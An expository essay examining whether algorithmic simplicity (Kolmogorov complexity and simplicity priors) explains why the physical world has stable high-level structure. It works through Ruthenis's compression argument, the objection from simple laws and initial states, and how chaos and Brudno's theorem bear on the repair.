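# Does algorithmic simplicity explain why the physical world has stable high-level structure?

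## What it means for a world to have stable high-level structure

A four-litre box of air at room temperature holds about 10^23 molecules. A full record of the gas needs at least six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for momentum. At thirty bits per number, that is roughly 2 × 10^25 bits. But the pressure, the temperature and the size of the box determine most of what a distant observer can predict about the gas, such as whether the lid will hold or how warm the box will feel.

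Much else in the world works the same way. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, gave the example of a water bottle on the podcast AXRP (2022). The bottle contains a mole or more of particles (a mole is about 6 × 10^23), but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Planets stay in their orbits however the atoms inside them move. Anyone who knows that an animal is a cat can predict a lot about it. It is not obvious why so little information is enough to describe or predict so much. One proposed explanation, based on algorithmic simplicity, is that worlds with this kind of structure have short complete descriptions, and that worlds with short descriptions are the ones we should expect.

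The observation is half of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) stated as two claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system, and the summaries that carry it are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn approximately the same summaries. If both hold, the concepts inside an AI system should largely match human ones, which would make it much easier to specify what people want the system to do.

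The claim that needs explaining is that the world abstracts well, because if it didn't, there would be no good summaries for different minds to agree on. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, and Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, list it as background and call some version of it uncontentious. Science could hardly work if it were false. The speed of a sled on a slope might in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but in Wentworth's example an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets a consistent speed. This doesn't explain why the world can be summarised so well. Wentworth's own answer is a physical one, that things interact only with their neighbours, and that noise and chaos wipe out most detail before it travels far. The appeal to simplicity differs in that it is meant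 to apply before anyone assumes a particular physics.

### States, summaries and stability

The low-level state of a system is its full physical configuration, which for a gas is the position and momentum of every particle. A high-level state is a short summary of the low-level state, such as the temperature. Many low-level states can have the same summary, so choosing a summary divides the possible low-level states into cells and treats the members of each cell as the same. This division is called a coarse-graining.

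Coarse-grainings are easy to define, but most of them are useless. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, describe a standard choice that divides the space of positions and momenta into cubes of volume h^(3N), where h is Planck's constant and N is the number of particles. These cells are far finer than anything a thermometer can register. Coarse-grainings with huge cells can be useless too. For example, we could record only whether the number of molecules in the left half of a box is even. This one-bit summary is well defined, but it doesn't help us predict whether the number will still be even a moment later.

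Unlike the even-or-odd bit, the temperature is stable. A high-level state is stable if someone who knows it now can largely predict it later without going back to the particles. The temperature of a sealed, insulated box is stable in this sense, and so are the position and velocity of a planet. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. On a computer chip, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero, and Wentworth points out in *Public Static: What is Abstraction?* that noise in the wires will occasionally produce a wrong output. A logic circuit is still a good description of the chip.

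Stability is different from being Markovian, a condition on coarse-grainings that Ebtekar and Hutter rely on. In a Markovian coarse-graining, the present cell fixes the probabilities of future cells, whatever came before. Repeated tosses of a fair coin meet this condition exactly, even though their results can't be predicted better than chance. So a Markovian coarse-graining keeps everything from the past that would help with prediction, but that may not be much. Physicists also have no general account of which realistic systems have even approximately Markovian coarse-grainings, which Ebtekar and Hutter list as an open problem.

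What counts as a good summary may depend on the observer: pressure may suit only creatures who care about pressure, while someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would want a different summary. Wentworth replies, in a conversation that Soto (2024) published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, that even this person should track the usual variables. Pressure, temperature and volume carry, to a very good approximation, all the information that an earlier state of the gas gives about a later one, including about single molecules, unless the two states are close together in time. This seems right for a gas, where collisions scramble everything else, but it is less clear whether it carries over to species or economies.

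A world is well-abstracting, then, when short high-level summaries carry most of what matters at a distance or later, and go on doing so.

### Description length

Simplicity in the proposed explanation means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) summarizes its properties.

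A program can print a string of a million zeros with a loop, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number "one million", which takes about 20 bits. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, the shortest program is almost always one that contains the whole record and prints it, so K is about a million. This is because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. The chance that a million tosses will produce a string that can be shortened by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million.

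Most things of interest lie between these extremes. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a good code can exploit the bias to describe a million tosses in only about 469,000 bits. The first million binary digits of π look like fair coin tosses, but a short program can print them.

K depends on the choice of computer only up to a constant. If a Java program prints x, then a LISP interpreter for Java, followed by that program, also prints x, so the values of K(x) in the two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter, however long x is. The size of this constant matters more than the textbook treatment suggests. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012)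 warns that the theorem sets no upper limit on the constant. Ebtekar and Hutter take a deliberately pessimistic case, an interpreter of 12 gibibytes, or about 10^11 bits. That is negligible compared with the 2 × 10^25 bits of the gas. But for two rival sets of physical laws, each of which might fit on a page, even a few hundred bits could change which set is simpler.

There is also no general way to calculate K. Trying every shorter program fails because some programs never halt, and no method can always identify which. Any file compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), but according to *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), no algorithm can compute lower bounds beyond a fixed constant. Anyone can therefore show that a history has a short description by writing one down, but the claim that unstructured histories need long descriptions relies on a counting argument, which establishes it for most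 of them but not for any particular one.

A prior is a set of weights that someone gives to the possibilities before seeing any evidence. A simplicity prior bases the weights on these lengths, giving a possibility x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. If the lengths for two computers differ by up to c bits, the weights differ by a factor of up to 2^c. Whether anyone has good reason to apply such a prior to whole worlds is contested.

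The prior favours a very regular string over any particular irregular one, but it does not automatically favour regular strings as a class. The string of a million zeros outweighs any single typical coin-toss string by a factor of around 2^1,000,000. However, there are about 2^1,000,000 typical coin-toss strings, and on the usual convention that a program must mark its own end, their combined weight is within a constant factor of the weight of the zeros. The same must be true of worlds. Whether the prior favours structured worlds as a class depends both on how much simpler a structured world is than a given unstructured one and on how many of each there are at each length.

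### Laws, initial state and history

People who call the universe simple may have any of three things in mind: its laws, its initial state, or its whole history, meaning the complete sequence of low-level states from start to finish. Where the laws are deterministic the three are linked. A program can store the laws, the initial state and the number of steps, and then run the laws forward, so that

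K(history) ≤ K(laws) + K(initial state) + K(number of steps) + a constant.

The number of steps takes very few bits to specify. The age of the universe in Planck times, the smallest unit of time that physicists usually consider, can be written in about 200 bits. Even so, the three can differ.

A world with simple laws can have a complex initial state. The rules for billiard balls bouncing in a box take a few lines. But if coin tosses decide where 10^23 balls start and how fast they move, the initial state takes about 10^25 bits to describe, and the history, which includes the initial state, takes at least about as many. General relativity likewise puts no limit on how complex the initial state may be. *Combinatorial Spacetimes* (1998), which starts from the hunch that the universe is simple, counts this as a weakness of the theory.

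Simple laws and a simple initial state can produce a complex history if the laws involve chance. Yurtsever (2002), in *Complex worlds from simple rules?*, gives the example of electrons that all start in the same state, spin "up" along one axis. An experimenter who measures each one along a perpendicular axis gets "left" or "right" at random, so the results are a random sequence, like coin tosses. Yurtsever argues that this randomness must be real. If simple deterministic rules had produced the results from a simple start, the record would have low complexity, and distant observers who share entangled particles could signal faster than light. On this argument, we have to give up either the simple initial state or determinism.

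Even a world with complex laws can have a simple history. Imagine a toy world with 2^20 (about a million) possible states, whose law is a randomly filled table listing which state follows each one. The table takes around 20 million bits to write down. If one entry sends a state to itself and the world starts in that state, its history is that state repeated forever, and the other entries have no effect on it.

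Quantum mechanics complicates what counts as the whole history. A program that prints every million-bit string in order is very short, although nearly every string on its list needs a million bits when described alone. The cosmologist Max Tegmark has argued that the universe is like the list. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) reports his argument that the quantum state near the Big Bang had a very short description, and that adding the laws and the elapsed time gives a concise description of the quantum state today. What observers see is still complex because they see only one branch of that state. According to *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (2001), Tegmark calls what they perceive apparent information, which can be enormous even when the algorithmic information in the whole state is small.

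Much familiar high-level structure is specific to one branch of the total quantum state. *How Nature is Conformable to Herself* (Hartle, 2019) describes a theory of the universe as a theory of its dynamics plus a theory of its quantum state, which together give only probabilities for different histories. Such a theory predicts that galaxies form, but their positions are mostly accidental. The regularities of cats do not follow from the theory either, because they come from what Hartle calls frozen accidents, chance events in evolution with lasting consequences. A very short description of the total quantum state would not specify the branch in which these accidents happened.

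### The steps the explanation needs

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* (Ruthenis, 2025) gives roughly the explanation from simplicity considered here. It starts from the claim that structure shortens descriptions. If the high-level history follows simple rules of its own, such as those of chemistry or evolution, then one can describe the low-level history by giving the high-level history and adding corrections for the details. "Simple" here has to refer to the history. If the laws are deterministic, and the laws and initial state are already simple, the history has a short description that doesn't mention temperatures or species, and it is hard to see how the structure would shorten it further.

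The next claim is that worlds with shorter descriptions are more likely, which is the simplicity prior applied to worlds. The explanation also requires that worlds with short descriptions tend to have high-level structure, not only that worlds with such structure tend to have short descriptions. The toy world in which nothing happens is about as simple as a history can be, but it contains nothing to summarise.

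The last step goes from structure in the world to shared concepts. Two learners could summarize the same world differently even if it were full of stable high-level states, so this step needs a reason for them to settle on the same summaries. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a condition under which one learner's summary must be recoverable from the other's. Their standard example of a quantity that meets this condition is the temperature of a gas.

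## The argument that structured histories have shorter descriptions

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason), argues that the world has high-level structure because a history with such structure takes fewer bits to describe than one without. Ruthenis published this compression argument on 26 September 2025, in the last of five daily posts that outline a way to build a model of the world that people could read much as they read a large computer program. The first post, *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025), treats it as an observed fact that the world is well-abstracting. People understand a body through its organs and an economy through its main actors, and Ruthenis takes the success of this habit as evidence that the world really is divided this way.

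### Stating shared facts once

Suppose someone records the position of every atom in a water bottle. Because the atoms are all in the bottle, the record repeats the bottle's rough position with every atom. A shorter record would give the bottle's position once and then each atom's position relative to it. This is the pattern Ruthenis has in mind, in which a description specifies the high-level state and then adds corrections to recover the low-level state.

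Information theory gives the size of the saving. The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the average number of bits it takes to record the value of X, given the probabilities of the possible values. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y shortens the record of X, on average. The cost of recording both together is

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y),

which is less than H(X) + H(Y) whenever I(X;Y) is positive. (Ruthenis's post prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the argument relies on the correct version.) If X and Y take 10 bits each and have 6 bits in common, the pair takes 14 bits instead of 20. Entropy is an average over many possible cases, while K measures a single object, but Kolmogorov complexity obeys the same equation up to an error that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths.

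The saving increases with the number of variables that repeat the same fact. For example, 1,000 variables of 10 bits each might share the same 6 bits and vary independently in the other 4. Recording every variable separately takes 10,000 bits. Recording the 6 shared bits once and the other 4 for each variable takes 6 + 4,000 = 4,006 bits, plus a short instruction for recombining them.

In the agenda, Ruthenis compares this to the programmers' rule "don't repeat yourself", because each shared fact appears only once, at a higher level. The low-level parts in the example are also independent given the high-level state, a condition Ruthenis takes from Wentworth's programme. Someone who already has the 6 common bits learns nothing about one variable from another. If the leftover bits were still correlated, a further summary could shorten the description, so 4,006 bits would not be the minimum.

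Real objects differ greatly in how much they repeat. In a crystal, each atom vibrates by about a hundredth of a nanometre around its own site. Recording one coordinate of an atom to the nearest thousandth of a nanometre in a box one metre wide takes about 40 bits. The position, orientation and spacing of the crystal determine about 35 of those bits, which leaves about 5 for the vibration. In a gas, the positions of the molecules have almost nothing in common, but the temperature determines how widely their momenta spread. If the record has to allow for molecules ten times as fast as those at room temperature, then stating the temperature, a single number, saves about 3.3 bits on each component of momentum. For the four-litre box of air, that saves around 10^24 bits, or about a twentieth of the full record.

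Under a simplicity prior, an arrangement of the 1,000 variables with the common bits outweighs a typical arrangement without them by a factor of nearly 2^5,994. But as with the string of zeros and the coin-toss strings, irregular arrangements are so much more numerous that they roughly cancel this advantage. Together, the arrangements with the common bits have less weight than the irregular ones, by a factor of two for each bit of the extra instruction, which might be some tens of bits long. The prior therefore doesn't make structure likely, though it makes it far more likely than coin tosses would, since they would practically never produce the common bits.

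### High-level laws, leaks and breaks

The argument is about histories, so suppose the 1,000 variables run for 1,000 moments, and the 4 independent bits of each variable take new random values at every moment. Recording every variable in full at each moment takes 10 million bits. Recording the common bits only once per moment takes 4,006,000 bits.

The description can be even shorter if the high-level history follows a law of its own, as Ruthenis says chemistry, evolution and microeconomics do. The 6 common bits can encode a number from 0 to 63. If this number goes up by one at each moment and returns to 0 after 63, its first value and the rule are enough to describe its history. The total drops to 4,000,006 bits plus the length of the rule. If the number instead takes a random walk, going up or down by one according to a coin toss, the description must also include every toss, which adds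 999 bits.

Ruthenis uses the random walk for a second version of the argument. Any complete description of the low-level history also describes the high-level history, since anyone can work out the high-level states from the low-level ones. In symbols,

K(high-level history) ≤ K(low-level history) + K(coarse-graining) + a constant.

Ruthenis argues that a history without robust levels amounts to a random walk at the high level. Random walks have long descriptions, so the low-level history must have a long description too.

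This version of the argument is weaker than it looks. The inequality only sets a minimum for the complexity of the low-level history, so a history that is very simple at the high level can still be complex at the low level. The temperature of a sealed, insulated box of gas hardly changes, but that does not make the molecules easy to describe. The same box also has an erratic high-level history, which records whether the number of molecules in its left half is even or odd. Almost any world has some erratic summaries, so finding one does not show that a world lacks structure. The argument would have to show that worlds in which every short summary is erratic have longer descriptions than worlds in which some are steady, when everything below the summary takes equally long to describe.

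In the example, stating the common bits once per moment saves 5,994,000 bits, while the high-level law saves at most a thousandth as much, 5,994 bits. A similar gap is expected whenever a few high-level facts stand for many low-level ones. Most of the compression comes from the way a thing's parts are correlated at any given moment, and comparatively little from the laws the thing follows over time. But those laws make a high-level state stable, and stability is a large part of what the explanation has to account for.

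High-level laws also have exceptions. For example, a government can fall, or a passing star can disturb the orbits of a planetary system. Ruthenis distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a leak, the high-level state briefly depends on low-level details and jumps to a value that the high-level law did not predict. In a break, a different high-level law replaces the old one. In both cases, the description needs a correction at that point, but the rest can stay the same.

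In the example, describing a leak takes about 16 bits: 10 to say at which of the 1,000 moments it happened, and 6 for the new value. Ten leaks take 160 bits, compared with the 6,000 needed to list the common part at every moment. A break takes more bits because the description has to include the new law. If the new law takes 200 bits to write down, the break takes 210, and the law has to hold for 35 moments to save that many. The compression argument therefore works even if laws have exceptions, as long as each regularity lasts long enough to save as many bits as it takes to state.

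Ruthenis also argues that many levels are better than one. Particles make up molecules, which make up cells, then organisms, then populations, and each level compresses the one below it. Suppose, for example, that the 1,000 variables are divided into 10 groups of 100. Of the 10 bits in each variable, 2 are common to all 1,000 variables, 4 are common only to the variable's own group, and 4 are independent. A description that uses only the groups takes 10 × 6 + 4,000 = 4,060 bits. Adding the top level reduces this to 2 + 10 × 4 + 4,000 = 4,042 bits.

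The top level saves only 18 bits here, because it summarises 10 groups rather than 1,000 variables. Under a simplicity prior, that still multiplies the weight by about 260,000. But it suggests that the highest levels, such as those of species and economies, shorten the description least. If the compression argument works, it is strongest for solid objects and weakest for the concepts that are hardest to specify to an AI system.

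Ruthenis suggests in a side remark that the argument may help with the problem of induction, the puzzle of why the past should be a guide to the future. If long stretches of history roughly match the output of a simple program, someone who compresses the past will find rules that still hold and can use them to predict the future.

### The objection from laws and initial state

One reader replied to the post that high-level descriptions do not shorten the description of a history if the lowest-level laws are very simple. This follows because, for deterministic laws, K(history) is at most K(laws) + K(initial state) + K(number of steps) + a constant, and none of these terms involves cells, species or temperatures. If the laws and the initial state have short descriptions, so does the history, whether or not it has high-level structure.

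Running the system for longer barely lengthens its description, because the number of steps takes so few bits to specify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point about the state at a single moment in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. If billiard balls start in a simple arrangement, that arrangement and the number of steps are enough to specify any later one. Their Kolmogorov complexity can therefore grow only logarithmically with time, even if they look more and more disordered. Aaronson raises this as a difficulty for using Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of entropy.

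According to the objection, repeated facts do make a history compressible, but a history without them can also have a short description. Suppose a 500-bit program contains the laws and the initial state of the 1,000 variables, and generates their whole history. The bits that looked independent would then be pseudo-random, and the description of about 4 million bits that uses the common part would be thousands of times longer than necessary. Adding high-level descriptions to the 500-bit program would only make it longer.

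A cellular automaton shows how disordered such a history can be. It is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update together in steps according to a fixed rule. In the automaton called rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The cell takes its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a table of 8 bits is enough to state the rule.

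If the row starts with a single black cell, the first three steps give 111, 11001 and 1101111, where 1 is black and 0 is white. After 1,000 steps the pattern is a triangle of about a million cells. It has regular stripes along its left edge, but much of the rest looks random. Wolfram, in *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, compares it to the digits of π, because the rule and the start determine every cell, yet no known method can find regularities in it from the output alone. Listing the cells would take about a million bits, but a program that contains the 8-bit rule, the starting cell and the number 1,000 might take a few hundred.

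A small change to the rule gives an orderly history from a program of almost exactly the same length. In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, this produces a pattern of nested triangles. The program differs from the previous one only in the 8 bits of the table. So when a short program generates a history, the history's short description is not evidence that it is orderly.

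Unlike known fundamental physics, Rule 30 can't always be run backwards, because different rows can lead to the same next row. But rules that preserve information can also produce intricate results. In a talk on computation and cosmology, Bennett (2018) showed a simple reversible automaton that can build structures of growing complexity from a simple start.

The bound can be even tighter than in these examples. Some philosophers of physics have discussed laws that specify both the initial state and how it changes, so that only one history is possible. The term K(initial state) then disappears from the inequality, since the description of the laws already includes the initial state.

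The objection applies only to the shortest possible description, which may be useless in practice. Ruthenis also expects a good enough compressor to discover abstract regularities in the Pile, a large collection of text. The objection doesn't rule this out, because no practical compressor could rerun the universe and then find the text inside it. Even with rule 30, a program given only the cells, with no information about their origin, would probably have to store most of them one by one. Aaronson thinks deterministic systems require a version of K that limits the program's resources, since nothing in them is truly random (*In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*). But when Ruthenis applies the simplicity prior to worlds, it uses ordinary K, which ignores how hard a description is to find and how long it takes to run.

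### One simple moment is enough

Ruthenis first answered that high-level structure might compress the initial state itself. A particular arrangement of galaxies goes back to a particular uneven distribution of matter in the early universe. If the later arrangement has a short description, then perhaps the earlier distribution does too, even if it looks like noise. Where the laws are reversible, a program could describe the later state, give the time at which it occurs, and run the laws backwards, so that

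K(initial state) ≤ K(state at time t) + K(laws) + K(t) + a constant.

The reader found it odd that a simple later state should determine the entire past. Usually, when things settle into a simple state, information about how they got there disappears. For example, a marble at the bottom of a bowl could have come from anywhere on the rim. Ruthenis replied that the laws of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their interactions, are reversible. The marble's energy has gone into the motion of atoms in the bowl and the air, and a complete description of those atoms would still determine where it started. The reader accepted this. But it also means that determining the past requires the complete low-level state, including heat, rather than just a short description of the galaxies.

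How much later structure could shorten the description of the initial state depends on how few initial states lead to that structure. Suppose the possible initial states are all the strings of N bits, and a fraction f of them lead to a history with galaxies. A program could run every possible initial state forward, list the ones that produce galaxies, and pick one by its position on the list. The position takes N − log2(1/f) bits, but the program also needs a definition of a galaxy. If one initial state in a thousand leads to galaxies, the list saves about 10 bits, which is probably less than the definition takes. If nearly all of them do, the list saves almost nothing.

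The compression argument has a problem whether structure is common or rare among initial states. If almost any initial state would produce the structure, it does not shorten the description, and the laws explain it without any appeal to simplicity. If very few initial states would produce it, it does shorten the description, but other initial states may be far simpler still, and those may not lead to structure.

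Ruthenis also considered whether the relevant initial state is that of the whole quantum multiverse, which might have a very short description, as in Tegmark's argument. Ruthenis was unsure whether fundamental physics allows such a simple initial state. If it does, the reader's objection gets stronger, because a very simple initial state leaves less for high-level structure to compress.

Ruthenis eventually conceded that none of these replies worked. A program can start from any moment in the history and generate the rest, so the shortest program starts from whichever moment is simplest to describe. Some structure in that moment makes the program shorter, but the other moments can be completely disordered without making it longer. A preference for short descriptions would therefore lead us to expect at least one structured moment, possibly the first, after which everything could become disordered.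 Ruthenis valued the objection at $20, from a fund for rewarding people who found mistakes or supplied useful information.

"Disordered" cannot mean "high K" here. Under reversible, deterministic laws, the complexities of any two moments differ by at most the length of a description of the laws and the time between the moments, plus a constant. The later moments look disordered, like the middle of the rule 30 triangle, but they still have short descriptions. They also might not resemble a gas that has settled down, which has a stable temperature and pressure. The bound also permits a world in which every useful summary becomes unreliable soon after the start.

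The concession also undermines Ruthenis's remark about induction, at least for high-level laws. A person who compressed the past perfectly would find the low-level laws, and those would still hold tomorrow. But the regularities of chemistry or economics could fail tomorrow without lengthening the description of the history, since the low-level laws would determine the failure.

A different reader agreed that the laws of the universe should be simple, but did not accept the simplicity of the initial state as a reason to expect anything. On that view the compression argument is much weaker, because two worlds with the same laws would have the same prior probability however structured their histories were. The wider dispute about simplicity priors includes whether a prior should apply to laws or to whole histories.

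### What a repair would need

The argument can work only if a history keeps gaining information that the laws and a short initial state do not contain. Without this new information, the description of a history grows only with the logarithm of its length, so a million steps add about 20 bits, however erratic the high-level history looks. If new information does keep entering, a high-level random walk that depends on real coin tosses adds about a million bits over the same period, while a high-level state that follows a simple law adds almost nothing. Ruthenis also wrote that structure throughout a history would require some randomness to interfere with the laws, so that nobody could compute the later states from the early ones.

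The new information has to be mostly incompressible, so a pseudo-random source wouldn't be good enough. If the coin tosses came from the middle column of rule 30, a short program could reproduce all of them, and the random walk would have as short a description as the orderly history.

The information also has to affect the high-level state. In the example with 1,000 variables, the independent bits add 4,000 bits at every moment, whether the common part follows a law or changes at random. Noise that stays at the low level lengthens the description of every history by the same amount, so it gives structured histories no advantage. The repair therefore has to show that noise affects the high-level state and lengthens its description in worlds without stable levels, but mostly doesn't in well-abstracting worlds.

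Noise might explain high-level structure without simplicity. The reader who raised the main objection suggested that if noise keeps entering the universe, its history will have a very long description, but high-level structure will be common anyway because it is more robust to noise than fine detail is. On this account, we see stable summaries because noise has scrambled everything else. A repaired argument would have to use simplicity to explain something that robustness doesn't, such as why the laws allow any robust summaries at all.

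Laws that involve chance would supply the new information directly. Ruthenis proposed that under deterministic laws, it could come from the initial state. If specifying that state exactly takes infinitely many digits, later parts of the history may depend on digits that made no difference earlier.

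## How chaos adds information to a history

Deterministic laws can keep adding information to a history if the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. A simple example is the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part.

In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left. Dropping the whole-number part then deletes the digit now left of the point. For example, 0.1011001… becomes 0.011001…, and then 0.11001…. Suppose an observer can see only whether x is in the left or the right half of the interval. The first binary digit is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half, so the observer learns one more digit of the starting value at each step.

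A forecast of the next 1,000 steps therefore takes about 1,000 binary digits, even though the law fits on one line. No measurement could supply that many. Locating a point in the observable universe to the nearest Planck length, the smallest length physicists usually consider, gives only about 205 digits along each axis, so the forecast would fail after about 205 steps.

If we record the history at a fixed precision, the bound from the laws and the initial state becomes

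K(history of n steps) ≤ K(laws) + K(first n digits of the start) + K(n) + a constant.

The second term can grow by one bit at every step, so the total can grow faster than the logarithm of n.

The doubling map can't run backwards because it deletes digits, but a related map called the baker's map is reversible. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the two pieces. The horizontal position follows the doubling map, and each digit that drops out of it becomes the first digit of the vertical position. No information is lost, but an observer with limited precision still sees a new digit at every step.

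### Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy

The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy measures how fast a system yields new information. Kolmogorov introduced it in 1958 and Sinai extended it in 1959, according to *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), which divides the calculation into three steps. First, divide the possible states into a finite number of cells, so that a trajectory becomes a sequence of cell labels. Second, choose the start at random from a distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged, find the entropy H(n) of the first n labels, and take the limit of H(n)/n as n grows. Third, take the highest rate that any finite partition can give:

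h = sup over finite partitions of lim H(n)/n.

The doubling map leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. If the cells are the two halves of the interval, all 2^n sequences of n labels are equally likely, so H(n) is n bits and the rate is one bit per step. If the cells are quarters, each label gives two binary digits, but the first repeats the second digit of the previous label. H(n) is then n + 1 bits, and the rate is still one bit per step. A single cell covering the whole interval gives a rate of zero. No finite partition gives more than one bit per step, so h = 1.

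The same rate appears in how fast nearby trajectories separate, which is measured by a Lyapunov exponent λ. With λ in bits per unit of time, a tiny gap grows roughly in proportion to 2^(λt). *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) describes estimating λ by fitting an exponential curve to the average distance between trajectories. The doubling map doubles every small gap, so λ = 1. A system with many dimensions has an exponent for each, and some may be negative because the dynamics squeeze states together in those directions. The baker's map has exponents of 1 and −1.

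Under Pesin's relation, h equals the sum of the positive exponents. According to Young's *Entropy in Dynamical Systems*, this holds for a smooth, reversible map if the distribution that the map leaves unchanged is equivalent to ordinary volume, meaning that the two agree on which sets of states have probability zero. Without that condition, the sum is only an upper limit on h. h can be smaller than the sum if trajectories leave the region of interest, because some of the stretching then does not increase the number of trajectories that remain.

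Because the number of possible label sequences grows exponentially with their length, Pesin's relation is very often the only workable way to calculate h, according to Falcioni, Palatella and Vulpiani in *The production rate of the coarse grained Gibbs entropy*.

### Brudno's theorem and its exceptions

The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is an average over many starts, while the argument from simplicity concerns the complexity of a single history. Brudno (1982), in *Entropy and the complexity of the trajectories of a dynamic system*, connected the two. The theorem applies to ergodic systems, in which almost every trajectory spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's probability. For a given partition of such a system,

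K(first n cell labels)/n → the entropy rate of that partition

for almost every start, and the highest such rate over all finite partitions is h. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have a total probability of zero.

The reason is, roughly, counting. If a partition has an entropy rate of r bits per step, nearly all the probability belongs to about 2^(rn) sequences of n labels. A program can specify one of these by its position in a list, which takes about rn bits. Few of them can have much shorter programs, because there are too few short programs. *Brudno's theorem for Z^d (or Z^d_+) subshifts* (Fuda and Tonozaki, 2015) extended the result from sequences to grids with any number of dimensions, using complexity per site in place of complexity per step.

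One exception for the doubling map is x = 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. It moves to 2/3, then back to 1/3, and repeats forever. As with the string of zeros, the program gets longer only because it must specify the number of steps, so the rate is zero. The rate is also zero for all other fractions, because their digits eventually repeat. The number π − 3 is another exception because a short program can calculate its digits, even though they look like coin tosses.

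Other exceptions have rates between zero and one. If each digit of the start is 1 with probability nine in ten, independently of the others, the rate is almost certainly about 0.469 bits per step, the same as for the biased coin. Such a start is typical of the biased distribution but not of the uniform one, and the doubling map leaves both distributions unchanged. So we can't use Brudno's theorem to find the complexity of a history until we say how the start was chosen.

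*Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy* (Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas, 2008) describes the exceptions more precisely. If a program can compute both the map and the distribution, the complexity rate equals h for every Martin-Löf random start, meaning one that passes every statistical test an algorithm could carry out. A simplicity prior, however, gives the most weight to individual starts that are not random in this sense, which the theorem does not cover.

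### Ruthenis's repair

Ruthenis used the growing need for digits to answer the objection that one simple moment is enough. Suppose a computer has to simulate a world from time 0 to time n while keeping its error within a fixed limit. In a chaotic world, the initial state has to be specified more precisely as n grows, so Ruthenis took its description to get longer too. Starting the program at another moment wouldn't shorten the description if that moment needed just as many digits.

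The next step of the repair is to specify those digits through high-level structure later in the history, which may take fewer bits than listing them. For a particular system to exist in the far future, many fine details of the initial state had to line up, so a description of the system carries information about those details. If it carries more bits of that information than it takes to write down, it shortens the description of the initial state. Ruthenis concluded that the simplest initial state for a history of n steps would produce a world that stays well-abstracting throughout.

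The doubling map shows how this could work. In a history of 1,000 steps, the point might alternate between left and right from step 501 to step 600 but otherwise move irregularly. The alternation is a simple high-level law, and it fixes 100 digits of the starting point. Stating the pattern, where it begins and how long it lasts might take 30 bits. Describing the whole starting point then takes about 930 bits instead of 1,000, even though its first 500 digits show no pattern.

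But very few starts have such a future. Fewer than one string in 2^c has a description c bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one start in 10^21 can be described with a saving of 70 bits. The repair therefore needs the simplicity prior, because a typical start hardly ever leads to structure that could shorten its description.

Even with the prior, the repair helps less than it seems to. There are 2^900 starts with this stretch of alternation, and each has about 2^70 times the weight of a typical irregular start. Together they have about 2^(−30), or a billionth, of the weight of the irregular starts. This is far more than the 2^(−100) that coin tosses would give, but the irregular starts still dominate. As with the 1,000 variables that share common bits, the bits saved in describing each start are offset by the smaller number of such starts, which leaves only the bits needed to state the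 structure.

The repair also assumes that a start with more digits has a longer description. According to Brudno's theorem, this is true for almost every start, but it is false for many of the starts with the highest prior probability. If the start is π − 3, for example, simulating a million steps takes about a million digits, but a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can generate them. The history looks like coin tosses throughout, and no high-level description could make it much shorter. So the original objection returns for digits that look random but have a short program, even though the required precision keeps growing.

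### Could a learner find the hidden digits?

One reader replied that, under the repair, no short program generates the deep digits of the initial state, and that this prediction is testable in principle. If such a program existed, an ideal learner could discover it from high-level observations alone and recover the full low-level state. By an ideal learner, the reader meant a Solomonoff inductor, which considers every possible program, gives shorter ones more weight, and discards those that disagree with the observations.

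For the doubling map, such a learner would see only a sequence of lefts and rights. If x started at π − 3, the program for π would soon outweigh the programs that list the observations. After perhaps a few hundred steps, the learner would predict nearly every later step correctly. It could then compute x to any precision, although each observation showed only which half x was in. In a more complicated world, high-level observations might not distinguish between all low-level states, so the learner would be less certain to recover the true one.

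No real learner can carry out this test in full, because no general method can calculate K. Finding a short program for the digits would refute the prediction, but a failed search would leave open whether one exists.

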